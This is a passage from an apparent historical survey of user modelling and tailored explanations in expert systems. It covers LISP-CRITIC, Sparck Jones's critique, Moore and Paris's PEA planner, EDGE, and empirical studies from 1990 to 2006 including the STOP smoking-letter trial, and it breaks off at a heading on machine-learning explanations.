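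In an earlier attempt, researchers had sorted programmers into novices, intermediates and experts and given each group its own fixed texts. Test users often found the explanations too basic or too difficult. When the researchers surveyed local programmers generally considered experts, they found wide differences in which parts of the language these programmers used and preferred. Mastaglio therefore modelled each person's knowledge concept by concept. His knowledge base covered 45 concepts and 103 LISP functions. The user model listed those that the user knew well or partly knew and left out the rest. An omission could mean that the user did not know the item or that the system had no evidence about it.

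In one worked case, the critic suggests replacing `cond`, a general way of choosing between cases, with the simpler `if`. According to the knowledge base, 13 concepts lie behind this suggestion, and the user's model lacks six of them. The critic explains three of the six (predicates, conditionals and tests), and the user accepts the change. It then updates the model in two ways:

1. Direct methods record what happened. They mark the three explained concepts as partly known, along with the rule behind the suggestion, since the user had to understand it well enough to decide. Rejecting the suggestion would have had the same effect on the rule.
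2. Indirect methods follow links in the knowledge base to whatever the newly marked items depend on. They add `cond` and `if`, as well as the other three missing concepts: evaluation, lists and symbolic expressions.

Just before the explanation, the system treated all six concepts as unknown. Afterwards it treated all six as partly known, although it had explained only three. The inference makes sense if the user understood the explanation, because someone who understands conditionals probably understands the concepts they are built on. But a user who lacked those basic concepts might have accepted the change without understanding it.

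Mastaglio tested the models on programs from an introductory course in artificial intelligence. Ten students volunteered, and he used the work of the four who had completed all three programming assignments and all the questionnaires. Before each assignment, the students rated their knowledge of 18 concepts and 30 functions. Mastaglio ran their programs through LISP-CRITIC himself and simulated the students' responses in two ways. In one, he accepted every suggestion without asking for an explanation. In the other, he asked for an explanation the first time each rule came up and then accepted the suggestion. He then correlated the concepts in each model with the student's next set of ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

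| Simulated response | Correlation after first assignment | Correlation after second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without an explanation | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Ask for an explanation, then accept | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The models thus corresponded somewhat to the students' own ratings, and more closely when the simulated student asked for explanations. The real students had received none of these explanations, but Mastaglio suggests that they were learning the same concepts from classes, textbooks and other people while they wrote their programs. The result may also partly reflect how the models worked. Without explanations, a model could not rate any concept above "partly known", so it could sort concepts into only two groups instead of three. The third group made it easier to match the ratings.

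The averages cover four students, whose individual correlations varied widely, from 0.08 to 0.92 without explanations and from 0.23 to 0.92 with them. The ratings were also the students' own estimates, which may have been wrong. Mastaglio could not make a useful comparison for functions, because few of those in the questionnaire appeared in the assignments.

He concluded that the system overestimated what users knew. It could mark a concept as well known without having explained it, by following links from other concepts. He recommended that these indirect inferences rate a concept no higher than "partly known", and that the system look for further evidence, such as correct use of a function in a later program.

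LISP-CRITIC also let users work around a mistaken model of what they knew. It printed related terms in bold, and users who found an explanation inadequate could click on a term to read more about it. After a click, the system raised its estimate of the user's knowledge, on the assumption that they had read and understood the text, even though they had probably clicked because they did not understand the term.

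## Doubts about user models and the use of follow-up questions, 1984–1993

GUMAC and LISP-CRITIC drew conclusions about people from a few remarks or lines of code, and were often wrong. Kass and Mastaglio hoped to reduce the errors with better rules. Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, thought that many would remain however good the rules became. She first set out her doubts in a 1984 technical report and returned to them in a longer analysis, *Realism about user modelling* (Sparck Jones, 1989). Designers commonly assumed that richer user models were better and that nothing in principle prevented them from building ever richer ones. She tested this assumption on imaginary systems that could understand unrestricted English and store whatever they inferred from it, which no real system could do. The only limitation she gave them was that they might lack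 general knowledge of the world. If even these systems soon ran out of reliable information about their users, better language processing would not solve the problem.

### Patients and agents

The word "user" can cover two people. Sparck Jones called the person who operates the system the agent and the person the decision is about the patient, even outside medicine. When a nurse types a man's symptoms into a diagnostic program, the nurse is the agent and the man is the patient. A customer using a diet program at home is both. Either role can also be absent, as when an engineer designs a machine and there is no human patient, or when a system monitors a patient automatically without an agent.

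She classified the properties a system might know about these people in three ways. A property can be objective, such as a temperature reading, or subjective, such as feeling worried. It can be static, staying the same throughout the session, or dynamic. It is also either a decision property, which the system needs to reach its decision, or a non-decision property, depending on the system's task. Someone's political beliefs are a decision property for a program that advises people how to vote, but not for one that teaches arithmetic. Only patients have decision properties, because the decision is never about the agent as such.

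A model can serve three purposes:

- **Effectiveness** is reaching the correct decision.
- **Efficiency** is reaching it economically, for example by ordering the most useful medical tests first.
- **Acceptability** is making the system's questions and decisions comprehensible, and perhaps agreeable, to the people involved.

Most of Kass and Finin's criteria for a good explanation fall under acceptability. In a consultation with MYCIN, the physician at the keyboard was the agent, so what the physician knew was a non-decision property, meaning one the program did not make decisions about. A tutoring program, however, makes its decisions about what the student knows.

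### A claim for benefits

Her main example is an imaginary system that calculates social security benefits. The patient is an elderly disabled woman who uses a wheelchair and has poor sight. She is Catholic, honest but suspicious of officials, and wrongly believes that benefits depend mainly on age. The agent is an experienced clerk who thinks the benefits system favours women too much.

A single fact about the woman, her disability, can serve all three purposes. It helps determine the amount she receives (effectiveness), narrows the search for benefits she might qualify for (efficiency), and gives the system a reason to cite when it explains the payment (acceptability). Because the clerk is experienced, the system can ask him questions in technical terms and refer to the relevant regulations. If the user model also records his prejudice, the system could word its questions to guard against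 biased answers and point out that the woman's sex did not affect the calculation.

The system starts without any of this information and has to work it out from what the clerk types. Sparck Jones wrote out the opening of such a conversation, with the conclusions the system might draw from each reply. The table gives some of them.

| What the clerk types | Possible conclusion | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
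| The applicant is "grade 3 disabled" | The clerk is experienced | One piece of jargon is slight evidence |
| She should get a "pretty lavish" benefit | The clerk is hostile to her | It depends on the tone of one phrase |
| Her pension is 17 pounds and 3 pence | She is honest | She may just like to be accurate |
| A priest sometimes gives her 2 pounds | She is a Catholic | Other churches have priests |
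| Nothing about her housing | She does not know that it matters | She may be hiding it |
| Her clothes "seem" rather worn | The clerk is hostile | He may be cautious about judging an old woman's clothes |

After two replies, the system has two possible explanations for the woman's silence about housing and two for the clerk's choice of words. All its information about her also comes through the clerk. It has her age and grade of disability, which it needs for the decision, because it asked for the applicant's details, but the conclusions about honesty, religion and hostility are doubtful.

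### Why modelling meets early limits

Sparck Jones pointed out that this kind of evidence can be unreliable, since most Catholics are not priests, or undiscriminating, since a priest need not be Catholic. Stereotypes have the same problems. A system might assume that an old woman is religious but find it very hard to establish that a particular old woman is not.

Decision properties are easier to deal with because the system's subject knowledge connects them. If a reported symptom does not fit the others, a diagnostic program has reason to check it and some idea of what to ask next. Religion and poor eyesight have no such connection. If the benefits system knew the woman's religion, it could suggest that she talk to her priest about a low payment, and if it knew she had poor eyesight, it could offer leaflets in large type. Either might help to make the system acceptable, but there are a great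 many such properties, and the system has no good reason to look for one before another.

Asking people directly also has a drawback. In another example, a customer tells an automated travel agent that he wants to go to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy trains or dislike flying. A reply that assumes he is short of money will seem odd if he is not, and asking for his motive may irritate him, especially if he has none. Sparck Jones preferred to list the trains, with their times and prices, and leave him to apply "his own model of himself".

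She still saw a need for some user modelling. A system with a human patient has to model the decision properties, and should go to some trouble to get them right. Beyond that, she recommended using stereotypes and whatever else is obvious or already known, without searching for more. She pointed out that even specialist library staff, whose job is to find out what readers need, often do not find it useful or possible to model them in much detail. A modest model is also unlikely to make people think the system is cleverer than it is.

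*Tailoring output to the user* (Sparck Jones, 1991) applies this reasoning to what a system tells people. In one example, a gardener in western Scotland asks whether peonies and ranunculuses need a lot of watering. The gardener may dislike watering, or be unable to afford the water or carry heavy cans. A system could guess the reason and answer accordingly. It could also say that the plants need water only in very dry weather, which is rare there, and then only a modest sprinkle each day. This answer takes one sentence and is useful whatever the reason. Sparck Jones concluded that strong personalisation was "a misconceived aim". For choosing a reply, "the user is his inputs", together with the decision properties and perhaps a stereotype that sets an assumed level of knowledge.

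The case is strongest for properties like religion and weaker for what a user knows about the system's subject, because concepts in a subject depend on one another. UMFE and GUMAC used those connections to infer some of a user's knowledge from the rest. The neutral answer about watering works because the three possible replies fit into one sentence, whereas a text that suited both of TAILOR's readers would have to describe the telephone's parts and trace the whole process from voice to sound. The examples are all invented, so they show how an inference could fail but not how often one would.

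### How human advisers recover

Johanna Moore of the University of Pittsburgh and Cécile Paris, who had moved to the University of Southern California, agreed that no system could count on a complete and correct user model. They drew a different conclusion from this in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models* (Moore and Paris, 1992): a system that could respond when an explanation failed would not need to get it right the first time. Earlier programs had tried to produce the best explanation at the first attempt.

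Their evidence came from conversations between people. In one that Moore recorded, a student asks a teacher for help with a program that does arithmetic. The program has to store operators such as plus and minus, and also needs their precedence, which determines the order of the calculation. The teacher suggests representing plus by 1 and minus by 2. The student asks whether plus and minus aren't both 1, and the teacher realises that the student has confused these codes with the precedence values, which are both 1. After a second explanation the student says only "Oh... uh... uh...", and the teacher tries another method.

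Later, the student asks whether to store the operator or its precedence, and the teacher says to store the operator. When the student asks "Only?", the teacher explains that the program can work out the precedence from the operator but not the reverse. Moore and Paris argue that a teacher with a complete model of the student would have given this reason at once. This teacher did not have a complete model, but the student still got the reason by asking a follow-up question.

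A single conversation cannot show how advisers generally behave, but other studies are consistent with it. In *The answer is in the question*, Aaronson and Carroll analysed thirty conversations between computer help-desk consultants and their clients. The consultants often changed their advice after a client proposed part of an answer and asked for confirmation, much as the student did with "both 1". Human advisers do start with a rough prediction about the person. Moore and Paris also cite work by Pierre Falzon and Béatrice Cahour, who found that experts quickly place a person in a stereotype, refine it as they talk, and replace it if the person's reactions show that it was wrong.

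### A planner that records its assumptions

To respond in this way, a program has to know what each part of its last explanation was for. A rule trace or a fixed passage of text carries no such information. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, described a system that recorded its purposes, methods and assumptions as it planned an explanation. Moore and Paris developed it as the explanation facility for the Explainable Expert Systems framework. It works in six steps:

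1. The expert system, or the module that interprets the user's questions, sets a communicative goal. This is an effect on the user, such as knowing a concept or wanting to do something.
2. The planner searches its library for plan operators, which are strategies for achieving goals of a given kind.
3. It checks each operator's constraints against the expert system's knowledge, the user model and the record of the conversation.
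4. It scores the remaining operators and selects one.
5. The operator sets smaller goals. One, the nucleus, is essential, and others, called satellites, support it. The planner repeats the process for each of them until it reaches simple acts such as informing or recommending.
6. It stores the result as a text plan and passes it to a program that writes the English sentences.

The text plan lists the purpose of each part of the explanation, the planner's assumptions about the user, and the other strategies the planner could have chosen.

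One operator is for persuading the hearer to do an act. In simplified notation, it reads:

> **Effect:** persuaded(hearer, do(*act*))
> **Constraints:** step(*act*, *goal*) ∧ has-goal(hearer, *goal*)
> **Nucleus:** for each such *goal*, motivate(*act*, *goal*)

In words, if the act is a step towards one of the hearer's goals, explain how it helps to achieve that goal. The planner uses the expert system's own knowledge, which it takes to be correct, to check that the act is a step towards the goal, and rejects any goal that fails this test. It uses the user model to check that the hearer has the goal. Because that model may be incomplete, the planner can still use a goal that is missing from it, but marks the goal as an assumption.

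This arrangement also guards against the kind of persuasion that Kass and Finin's conditions had permitted. The planner looks for goals in the record of how the expert system reached its recommendation, and the user model only helps it choose among them. An investment adviser built this way could not recommend a fund for its low fees and then tell a user who disliked tobacco that it had chosen the fund to avoid tobacco. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists this requirement first and calls it fidelity. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the facility must build it from the knowledge the system used to solve the problem.

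For step 4, the planner adds up five scores, each multiplied by a weight that the designer sets by hand. The scores measure how many assumptions an operator needs, how many of its concepts the user knows, how many of them have already come up, how specific the operator is, and how long the text will be. A weight of −0.9 on assumptions, for instance, makes the planner strongly avoid them. The planner also runs in one of two modes. In verbose mode, it defines any term that is not in the user model. In terse mode, it uses the term, records the assumption that the user knows it, and waits for a reaction.

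### A conversation with the Program Enhancement Advisor

Moore and Paris demonstrated the planner with the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), which suggests improvements to LISP programs. PEA's user model is an overlay that starts with a few concepts every user is assumed to know, such as "function" and "storage location". PEA then reads the user's program and adds the concepts that its functions seem to depend on. If the user has written `(SETQ X 1)`, which stores the value 1 under the name X, PEA assumes they know `SETQ`, values, assignment and simple variables.

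In the main example, the user asks PEA to make a program easier to read and maintain. PEA recommends replacing `(SETQ X 1)` with `(SETF X 1)`. Both do the same thing here, but `SETF` can also store a value in places that a function picks out, such as the first half of a pair. PEA calls all the places that `SETF` can fill "generalized variables".

The user types "Why?", and PEA sets the goal of persuading the user to make the change. In the expert system's design record, it finds six goals that the change would serve, ranging from applying this replacement to improving the program. Two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain, are in the user model. PEA picks the second because it is more specific. It replies that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain by applying transformations that have this effect, and defines such a transformation as one in which the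 "right-hand side" (the new code) has a more general use than the "left-hand side" (the code it replaces). It adds that `SETF` can assign a value to any generalized variable and `SETQ` only to a simple one. Because PEA is in terse mode and "generalized variable" is not in the user model, the text plan records an assumption that the user knows the term.

When the user types "Huh?", PEA searches the text plan for something that could have gone wrong. It finds the assumption that the user knows what a generalized variable is, and sets a new goal of teaching the concept. Three operators could achieve this without further assumptions. Describing the concept as a member of a larger class or giving examples would each connect it with two concepts the user knows. Starting from simple variables and generalizing would connect it with four, so PEA does that. It explains that simple variables are storage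 locations named by symbols, and that a generalized variable is a storage location that any access function can name.

The user types "Huh?" again. This time the planner made no assumptions, so PEA treats the whole explanation as failed and replaces it. One of its recovery rules is to try examples after a description of a concept fails. PEA gives as examples the two halves of a pair, which LISP programmers access with the functions `CAR` and `CDR`, both of which appear in the user's program.

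PEA could also interpret a repeated "Why?" better than MYCIN. In a second conversation that Paris describes in *Explainable Expert Systems*, PEA tells the user that replacing `SETQ` with `SETF` enhances maintainability, and the user asks why. MYCIN's method would move up to the next goal and explain why the program should be more maintainable. Paris observes that most people would be asking about the last thing said, which is that this change makes a program easier to maintain. PEA explains why it does, because the text plan shows which statement is in focus.

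### What "Huh?" can and cannot reveal

The first recovery depends on the user model. PEA could trace "Huh?" to one term because the model already listed assignment, values and simple variables as known. If the model had been empty, the text plan would also have recorded assumptions about those three concepts, and PEA would have had several possible causes to choose from.

Even so, PEA might have picked the wrong cause of the user's confusion. Its explanation also used the term "right-hand side" of a transformation. The published user model lists neither "right-hand side" nor "transformation", and the published text plan records no assumption about either. A user puzzled by those terms would have typed the same "Huh?" and received a description of generalized variables.

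A false entry in the user model does more harm than a missing one. Moore and Paris consider what would happen if the model wrongly showed that the user knew what a generalized variable was. The planner would record no assumption about the term, so it could not identify it as the source of trouble. It would try to explain everything again in another way. If it had no other strategy, it would show a menu of questions about the explanation, including "What is a generalized variable?", and the user would have to find the problem. PEA could easily make this error, because a programmer can copy a function without understanding it. Mastaglio's models of LISP programmers had also overestimated what people knew.

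Moore and Paris acknowledge that people "cannot always pinpoint" what they do not understand. Sparck Jones had noticed the same problem in libraries, where readers cannot properly specify the information they need because they do not have it yet. Users could get round this by asking "Huh?", which signalled trouble without identifying the cause, or by selecting part of an explanation on a display to get a menu of questions about it.

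Neither helps a person who has misunderstood without noticing. The student with the arithmetic program revealed a confusion by suggesting that plus and minus were both 1, and the teacher recognised its source. PEA accepted questions only in a restricted form of English, and its overlay could not represent a user's belief that conflicted with the system's knowledge. Moore and Paris set such misconceptions aside. Their evidence from human conversation therefore supports a broader kind of recovery than their program could perform.

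PEA also learned little from failed explanations, because the version that Moore and Paris describe updated its user model only from answers to its own questions. They thought it could eventually treat a definition as understood if the user asked no question afterwards, but they wanted studies of what people's follow-up behaviour shows. The program cannot tell a user who has understood from one who is too embarrassed to type "Huh?" again.

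### EDGE: updating the model during the explanation

Alison Cawsey, then at the University of Edinburgh, built EDGE (Explanatory Discourse Generator), which taught people how simple electronic circuits work. It relied more on the current state of the user model while explaining. In *Generating Explanatory Discourse* (Cawsey, 1989), she argued that a system must update its assumptions about a user's knowledge during the dialogue, because what it should say next depends on those assumptions.

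EDGE planned explanations at two levels, with one set of rules for choosing the content and another for managing the exchange with the user, including interruptions (Cawsey 1991, *Generating Interactive Explanations*). Cawsey based both sets on transcripts of people explaining circuits. According to Carberry's review of Cawsey's book *Explanation and Interaction*, explanations given in conversation had much the same content as those given without interaction. EDGE could therefore use existing methods for choosing content and add rules for conversation.

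The user began by stating a level of expertise, which gave EDGE a stereotype and a first overlay model. It then explained the circuit one sentence at a time, pausing after each so the user could respond through a menu. If the user asked about something due to come up later, EDGE could reply that it would get to that in a moment. If the user insisted, it answered and then resumed the explanation.

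An answer in these exchanges could directly change the user model's entry for a particular concept. It could also raise or lower the user's presumed level of expertise, which changed what EDGE assumed the user knew about concepts that nobody had mentioned. EDGE used the revised model to decide what background to include in the rest of the explanation. If the model left it unclear whether the user knew a concept, EDGE could ask before choosing an approach. When an explanation failed, it could withdraw an assumption about what the user knew or try a different content rule.

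Adjusting the general level lets a few answers affect many entries, but it brings back the problem of describing a person's knowledge with one rating.

Cawsey asked people to use EDGE to learn about four circuits and then fill in a questionnaire. Carberry reports that the main purpose was to find possible improvements, not to test the approach. The trial did not establish whether updating the user model produced better explanations than leaving it unchanged. Carberry also notes that the menus and the system's control of the explanation limited what users could do.

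Moore and Paris considered EDGE's approach well suited to teaching, where the system has a set of topics to cover. An expert system gives advice and then explains only what the user asks about, so it cannot plan a whole lesson in advance. They suggested that a complete system would combine the two methods.

### Prediction and repair

Moore and Paris kept a user model because they needed one to choose goals, examples, analogies and terms. An analogy, for example, is useless if the user knows neither of the things compared. They argued that follow-up questions would let the system rely less on the model, so the model no longer had to be complete or correct.

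If users can ask follow-up questions, a system can misjudge more of them and still do better by tailoring its explanations. In the earlier calculation, half the users were novices, a misjudged novice lost 4 units, and a knowledgeable user who read the longer text written for novices lost 1. Tailoring beat giving everyone the longer text only if the system misjudged fewer than 20% of all users. Suppose that nine out of ten misjudged novices ask for help, and that each of them loses only 1 unit by asking. The average loss for a misjudged novice falls from 4 units to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and the limit rises from 20% to 1/(1.3 + 1), or about 43%. If only half of the misjudged novices ask, the limit rises to about 29%.

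If asking were easy enough, a system could give everyone the short text and wait for questions instead of predicting who needs more. With nine out of ten novices asking, this would be better than giving everyone the long text if each question added less than about two-thirds of a unit of loss. At a quarter of a unit per question, a user model that misjudged fewer than about 38% of users would still reduce the average loss, leaving aside the cost of building it.

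All these figures are invented, and Moore and Paris report no trial that could supply real ones. But the result depends heavily on the proportion of users who notice a problem and ask about it. That proportion is probably high for an unfamiliar term, such as "generalized variable". It is likely to be much lower for a step that the system has silently left out, or for a student who reads the explanation already believing that tetracycline harms the kidneys. To find such errors, a system would have to test what people had understood, as a teacher does, and Moore and Paris thought this inappropriate for people who had only come for advice.

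## Experiments with people who used expert-system explanations, 1990–2006

In the 1990s, researchers in information systems, a field that studies how organisations use computers, began to run experiments to find out how often people ask about an explanation and what they gain from the answer. They gave auditors, accountants and students programs, often simulated expert systems, that offered fairly simple explanations, and recorded what people looked at and what they decided. Moore and Paris had run no such trial, and the 1981 survey of physicians had only asked them what they thought they would want.

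Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, proposed a framework that separated an explanation's effects on what users learn, what they think of the program and how well they judge a case. Users may welcome an explanation, or accept the program's advice more readily because of it, without making better decisions.

### What novices and experts looked at

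For a doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal (1993) had 80 novices and experts make judgments with the help of a financial-analysis program. The program offered three types of explanation. Broadly, How explanations described how the program reached a result, Why explanations gave the reasons behind it, and Strategic explanations described the overall plan. Feedforward explanations came before the program's conclusions and dealt with its information in general terms, while feedback explanations came afterwards and dealt with the conclusions themselves.

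Expertise did not affect the proportion of explanations that people used, but it did affect which types they used. Overall, people used feedback explanations more than feedforward ones, and How and Why explanations more than Strategic ones.

Mao (1995), in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, gave a realistic financial problem to 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. The professionals made a much higher percentage of their requests for How explanations than the students did, and lower percentages for Why and Strategic explanations. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments showed that the two groups used explanations for different purposes.

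An experiment published in 2006 used a fully working expert system instead of a simulation. All 146 participants were insolvency professionals. The 64 partners and managers were classed as experts and the 82 less senior staff as novices, though the novices still knew far more about insolvency than the general public. The novices used more definitions and more feedforward explanations, which they could read while entering information. The experts used more feedback explanations and more explanations of procedure.

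In both later experiments, experts took a particular interest in how the program worked. This casts some doubt on BLAH's premise that a program should leave out whatever the user already knows, because an expert who could supply a step may still want to check that the program got it right. A user model that records only what people know can't distinguish a step that bores them from one they want to inspect.

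The results support offering different kinds of explanation, but they are weaker evidence for user models. Everyone in these experiments chose their own explanations, so their choices differed without any program having to predict what each person wanted. People may also not choose the explanations that would help them most.

### Whether asking is worth the effort

Gregor and Benbasat reviewed this research in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999). They explained people's choices about using explanations partly in terms of mental effort, arguing that people consult an explanation when they expect it to be worth the trouble of getting and reading it. In their account, it usually is when something in the program's output looks wrong, when the user wants to learn, or when the user needs a particular piece of knowledge to go on with the problem.

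Dhaliwal's results fit this account fairly well. People used the fewest explanations when they agreed with the program very strongly or hardly at all, and more when their agreement was in between. People who fully agree have little to find out, and those who think the program is plainly wrong may have stopped taking it seriously, although the result could have other causes.

*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to call up. The results indicated that even a single keystroke could deter people from looking at an explanation, and so affect their opinion of the system.

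Mao tested the effect of easier access by comparing two versions of the program that contained the same information, one with explanations in linear text and the other with explanations in hypertext. Mao and Dhaliwal, in *Use of hypertext to provide explanations in knowledge-based systems*, describe a simulated hypertext program, Hyper-FINALYZER, which linked its conclusions to the underlying financial knowledge and linked related concepts to one another. With hypertext, both novices and experts asked for more "deep" explanations, which supplied this underlying knowledge. The share of How explanations among the deep explanations requested was about 28% in the linear version and 42% in the hypertext version.

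What looks like a user's preference therefore depends partly on the interface. If a program had inferred from the linear version that its users had little interest in How explanations, that inference would have partly reflected how hard the explanations were to reach. Similarly, MYCIN's detail setting may have been seldom used partly because it required physicians to choose a number.

These findings also bear on Moore and Paris's plan to let users repair a bad explanation by asking about it. If one keystroke can discourage people, many who are slightly confused will not type "Huh?". Gregor and Benbasat made recommendations that do not require a model of the user. They suggested showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, and otherwise providing them through hypertext links. They also recommended explanations that address the case at hand over generic ones.

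### Accepting the advice

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked whether explanations change what people believe. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system, which provided traces of its reasoning, justifications for it and explanations of its strategy.

Ye and Johnson found that explanations could make the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and that justifications changed their attitudes most. The comparison of automatic and optional explanations also found that justifications strongly influenced users' opinions, even about how easy the system was to use.

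Gregor and Benbasat's explanation draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a warrant allows the step from the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. In the tetracycline example, the data are that the patient is under eight, the claim is that the patient should not have the drug, and the warrant is the rule connecting them. MYCIN could print all three but not the backing, which is the harm to growing teeth, so its trace gave a sceptical reader no reason to believe the rule.

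The insolvency professionals were also more likely to follow the system's recommendation when it had an explanation facility. Experts who used more feedback explanations followed the recommendation more closely, but this finding is harder to interpret because they chose how many to read. Reading may have persuaded them, or those who already took the advice seriously may have read more. Dhaliwal's study shows that agreement and use are related, which is consistent with both possibilities.

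Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, found that experts working in their own field were more critical and more involved than novices. This suggests that the content of an explanation matters more to experts than simply having one.

None of these findings shows that people were right to accept the advice. Ye and Johnson expected their results to extend to other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to check. A convincing explanation for bad advice would also do the most harm in those fields. To detect that harm, an experiment has to include some wrong advice and measure whether explanations help people reject it, as some later experiments with machine learning did.

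### Making better decisions

Dhaliwal measured how accurate people's judgments were and how useful they rated the explanations. People who used more feedback explanations made more accurate judgments but did not rate the explanations as more useful. The improvement in accuracy came from using the Why type of feedback explanation. People who used more feedforward explanations rated them as more useful but were no more accurate.

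This is a problem for any system that learns about its users from their reactions. If Dhaliwal's program had offered more of whatever people rated highly, it would have shown them more of the explanations that had no effect on their accuracy. Dhaliwal's participants, like the insolvency professionals, chose how many explanations to read, so the more careful ones may have both read more and judged better.

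Mao's comparison avoids much of this difficulty because the two groups used different versions of the program. The hypertext version significantly improved the accuracy of people's decisions. Comments that participants made aloud suggest this was because people could find the recommendations hard to understand without the necessary background knowledge or a way to get it, especially when the recommendations involved unfamiliar concepts. This is the best evidence from the period that better access to explanations improves decisions. The hypertext version gave all its users the same material and let them find their own way through it, so the result supports offering a range of explanations for people to choose from.

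### Tailored text against fixed text

None of these experiments compared an explanation written for an individual with one written for everybody. Zukerman and Litman, reviewing dialogue systems with user models, wrote that the adaptations were intuitive but that nobody had "seriously evaluated" their usefulness. Researchers were beginning to run evaluations by then, but often they tested something other than explanation. In one experiment the review describes, a telephone-style timetable system that adapted to how well it was recognising a caller's speech outperformed a version that did not adapt. That system had to detect when it was recognising speech poorly, which is easier than working out what someone knows about medicine.

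Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring*, came closer. Their program, GEA (Generator of Evaluative Arguments), wrote short arguments in favour of a house. A questionnaire first established how much each person cared about features such as location, architectural style and distance from work. The program then estimated the value of a house *e* to that person as:

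> *v*(*e*) = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *v<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the house's *i*th feature, *v<sub>i</sub>* is how much the person likes it on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The model determined which features to mention, in what order and with which adjectives. In the published example, one buyer reads about the house's location first and learns that the house's quality is "good". Another buyer reads first that the house's quality is "excellent", and also learns that it is Victorian, the style this buyer prefers.

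The experiment had 30 participants in three groups of ten. Each participant chose four favourite houses from a set, and the program then presented a new one designed to appeal to them. One group read a tailored argument for the new house, one read an argument written for an average buyer who gave every feature equal weight, and one read no argument. The main measure was how much participants liked the new house compared with their earlier choices.

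This design isolates the effect of tailoring on persuasion. It tests Kass and Finin's criterion of convincingness, because a higher score for the tailored argument would mean that it had made the house more attractive. A higher score would not show that people understood the recommendation better or chose a better house. With groups of ten, the experiment could also detect only a large difference.

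A much larger trial tested tailored advice to smokers. Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001), in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, recruited 2,553 smokers through six general practices in Aberdeen, Scotland. All of them filled in a questionnaire about their smoking, their reasons for liking and disliking it, and whether they intended to stop. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

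- **Tailored letter:** a program called STOP used the person's answers to select the topics and wording. Someone who did not want to stop even if it were easy received a letter that acknowledged this, while someone who planned to stop within a month received practical advice on doing so.
- **Standard letter:** the researchers ran a blank questionnaire through the same program and sent everyone in the group the resulting text.
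- **No advice:** the letter only thanked the person for taking part.

Six months later, the researchers used saliva tests to check claims of having stopped, and counted anyone they could not confirm as still smoking.

| Group | People | Confirmed as having stopped | Remembered a letter about stopping | Kept the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 857 | 30 (3.5%) | 64% | 29% |
| Standard letter | 846 | 37 (4.4%) | 46% | 19% |
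| No advice | 850 | 22 (2.6%) | 21% | – |

The tailored letters were more memorable than the standard letter, and more people kept them, but they did not lead more people to stop smoking. Recipients did not find them more useful or relevant either. However, among heavy smokers who had not stopped, those who received a tailored letter were more likely than those who received no advice to have moved closer to trying.

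The trial was large, but few people in any group stopped smoking, so it can't rule out a small benefit from tailoring. The counts give a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the tailored letter, compared with the standard one, from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 1.0. STOP's developers called the trial probably the most rigorous test of its kind for a program that generates text (Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*).

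Unlike expert-system explanations, the letters gave advice without explaining a program's reasoning, and STOP adjusted them mainly to readers' motivation and circumstances rather than their knowledge. Many smokers already understand why they should stop, so a clearer explanation may have had little to add. Readers also could not ask questions. The result therefore does not refute Kass and Finin's argument about novices and unfamiliar terms, but it does show that a detailed model of the reader, built from the reader's own answers, can make a text feel more personal without making it more effective. *Lessons from a failure*, a later account by the developers, notes that papers in artificial intelligence rarely report negative results, so other attempts at tailoring may have failed and gone unreported.

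### Why commercial systems kept the rule trace

In 2004, Lacave and Diez found that real-world applications seldom used the explanation methods developed since MYCIN. Most expert systems and software packages at the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had, even though work on MYCIN had begun some thirty years earlier.

The way companies sold the technology accounts for part of this. Many products were shells, which supplied an inference engine and left customers to add the knowledge base. Southwick's example is KEE, IntelliCorp's shell, which had sophisticated graphics for displaying a knowledge base but only basic HOW and WHY explanations. A shell has to work for any subject, and a rule trace does, because it needs only the rules. Justifications also need causes and principles, which shells had no way to collect. Tailoring explanations to the user needs still more information, such as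 Wallis and Shortliffe's scores for every concept or Mastaglio's links between concepts.

In *Metadoc*, Boyle and Encarnacion (1994) described an online manual for the AIX operating system that showed novices more explanation and experts more detail. To adapt two chapters, about seventy printed pages, they had to break up the text, classify its concepts by difficulty and write passages that would read smoothly at every level. They found that this took much longer than writing ordinary prose. A company that revised its product every year would also have had to keep those passages up to date.

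The research gave buyers little reason to pay for user models. Zukerman and Litman described most language systems with user models as research prototypes that worked only in restricted fields, and many early dialogue systems handled only a few carefully prepared examples. The experiments suggested cheaper improvements: including justifications, placing them where people would see them, and linking them to the background knowledge.

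## Machine-learning explanations and the people they are for, 2016–2026

As expert systems declined, so did research on how they should explain themselves. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) calls the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". Interest returned with machine learning, in which a program works out its own method from examples. MYCIN could print Rule 009 because a person had written it, but a deep neural network computes its answers using millions of numbers that it acquires in training, and a printout of those numbers would explain little even to its builders. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA invited proposals for a programme on explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, which became the name for the whole field.

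### One list of weights for everybody

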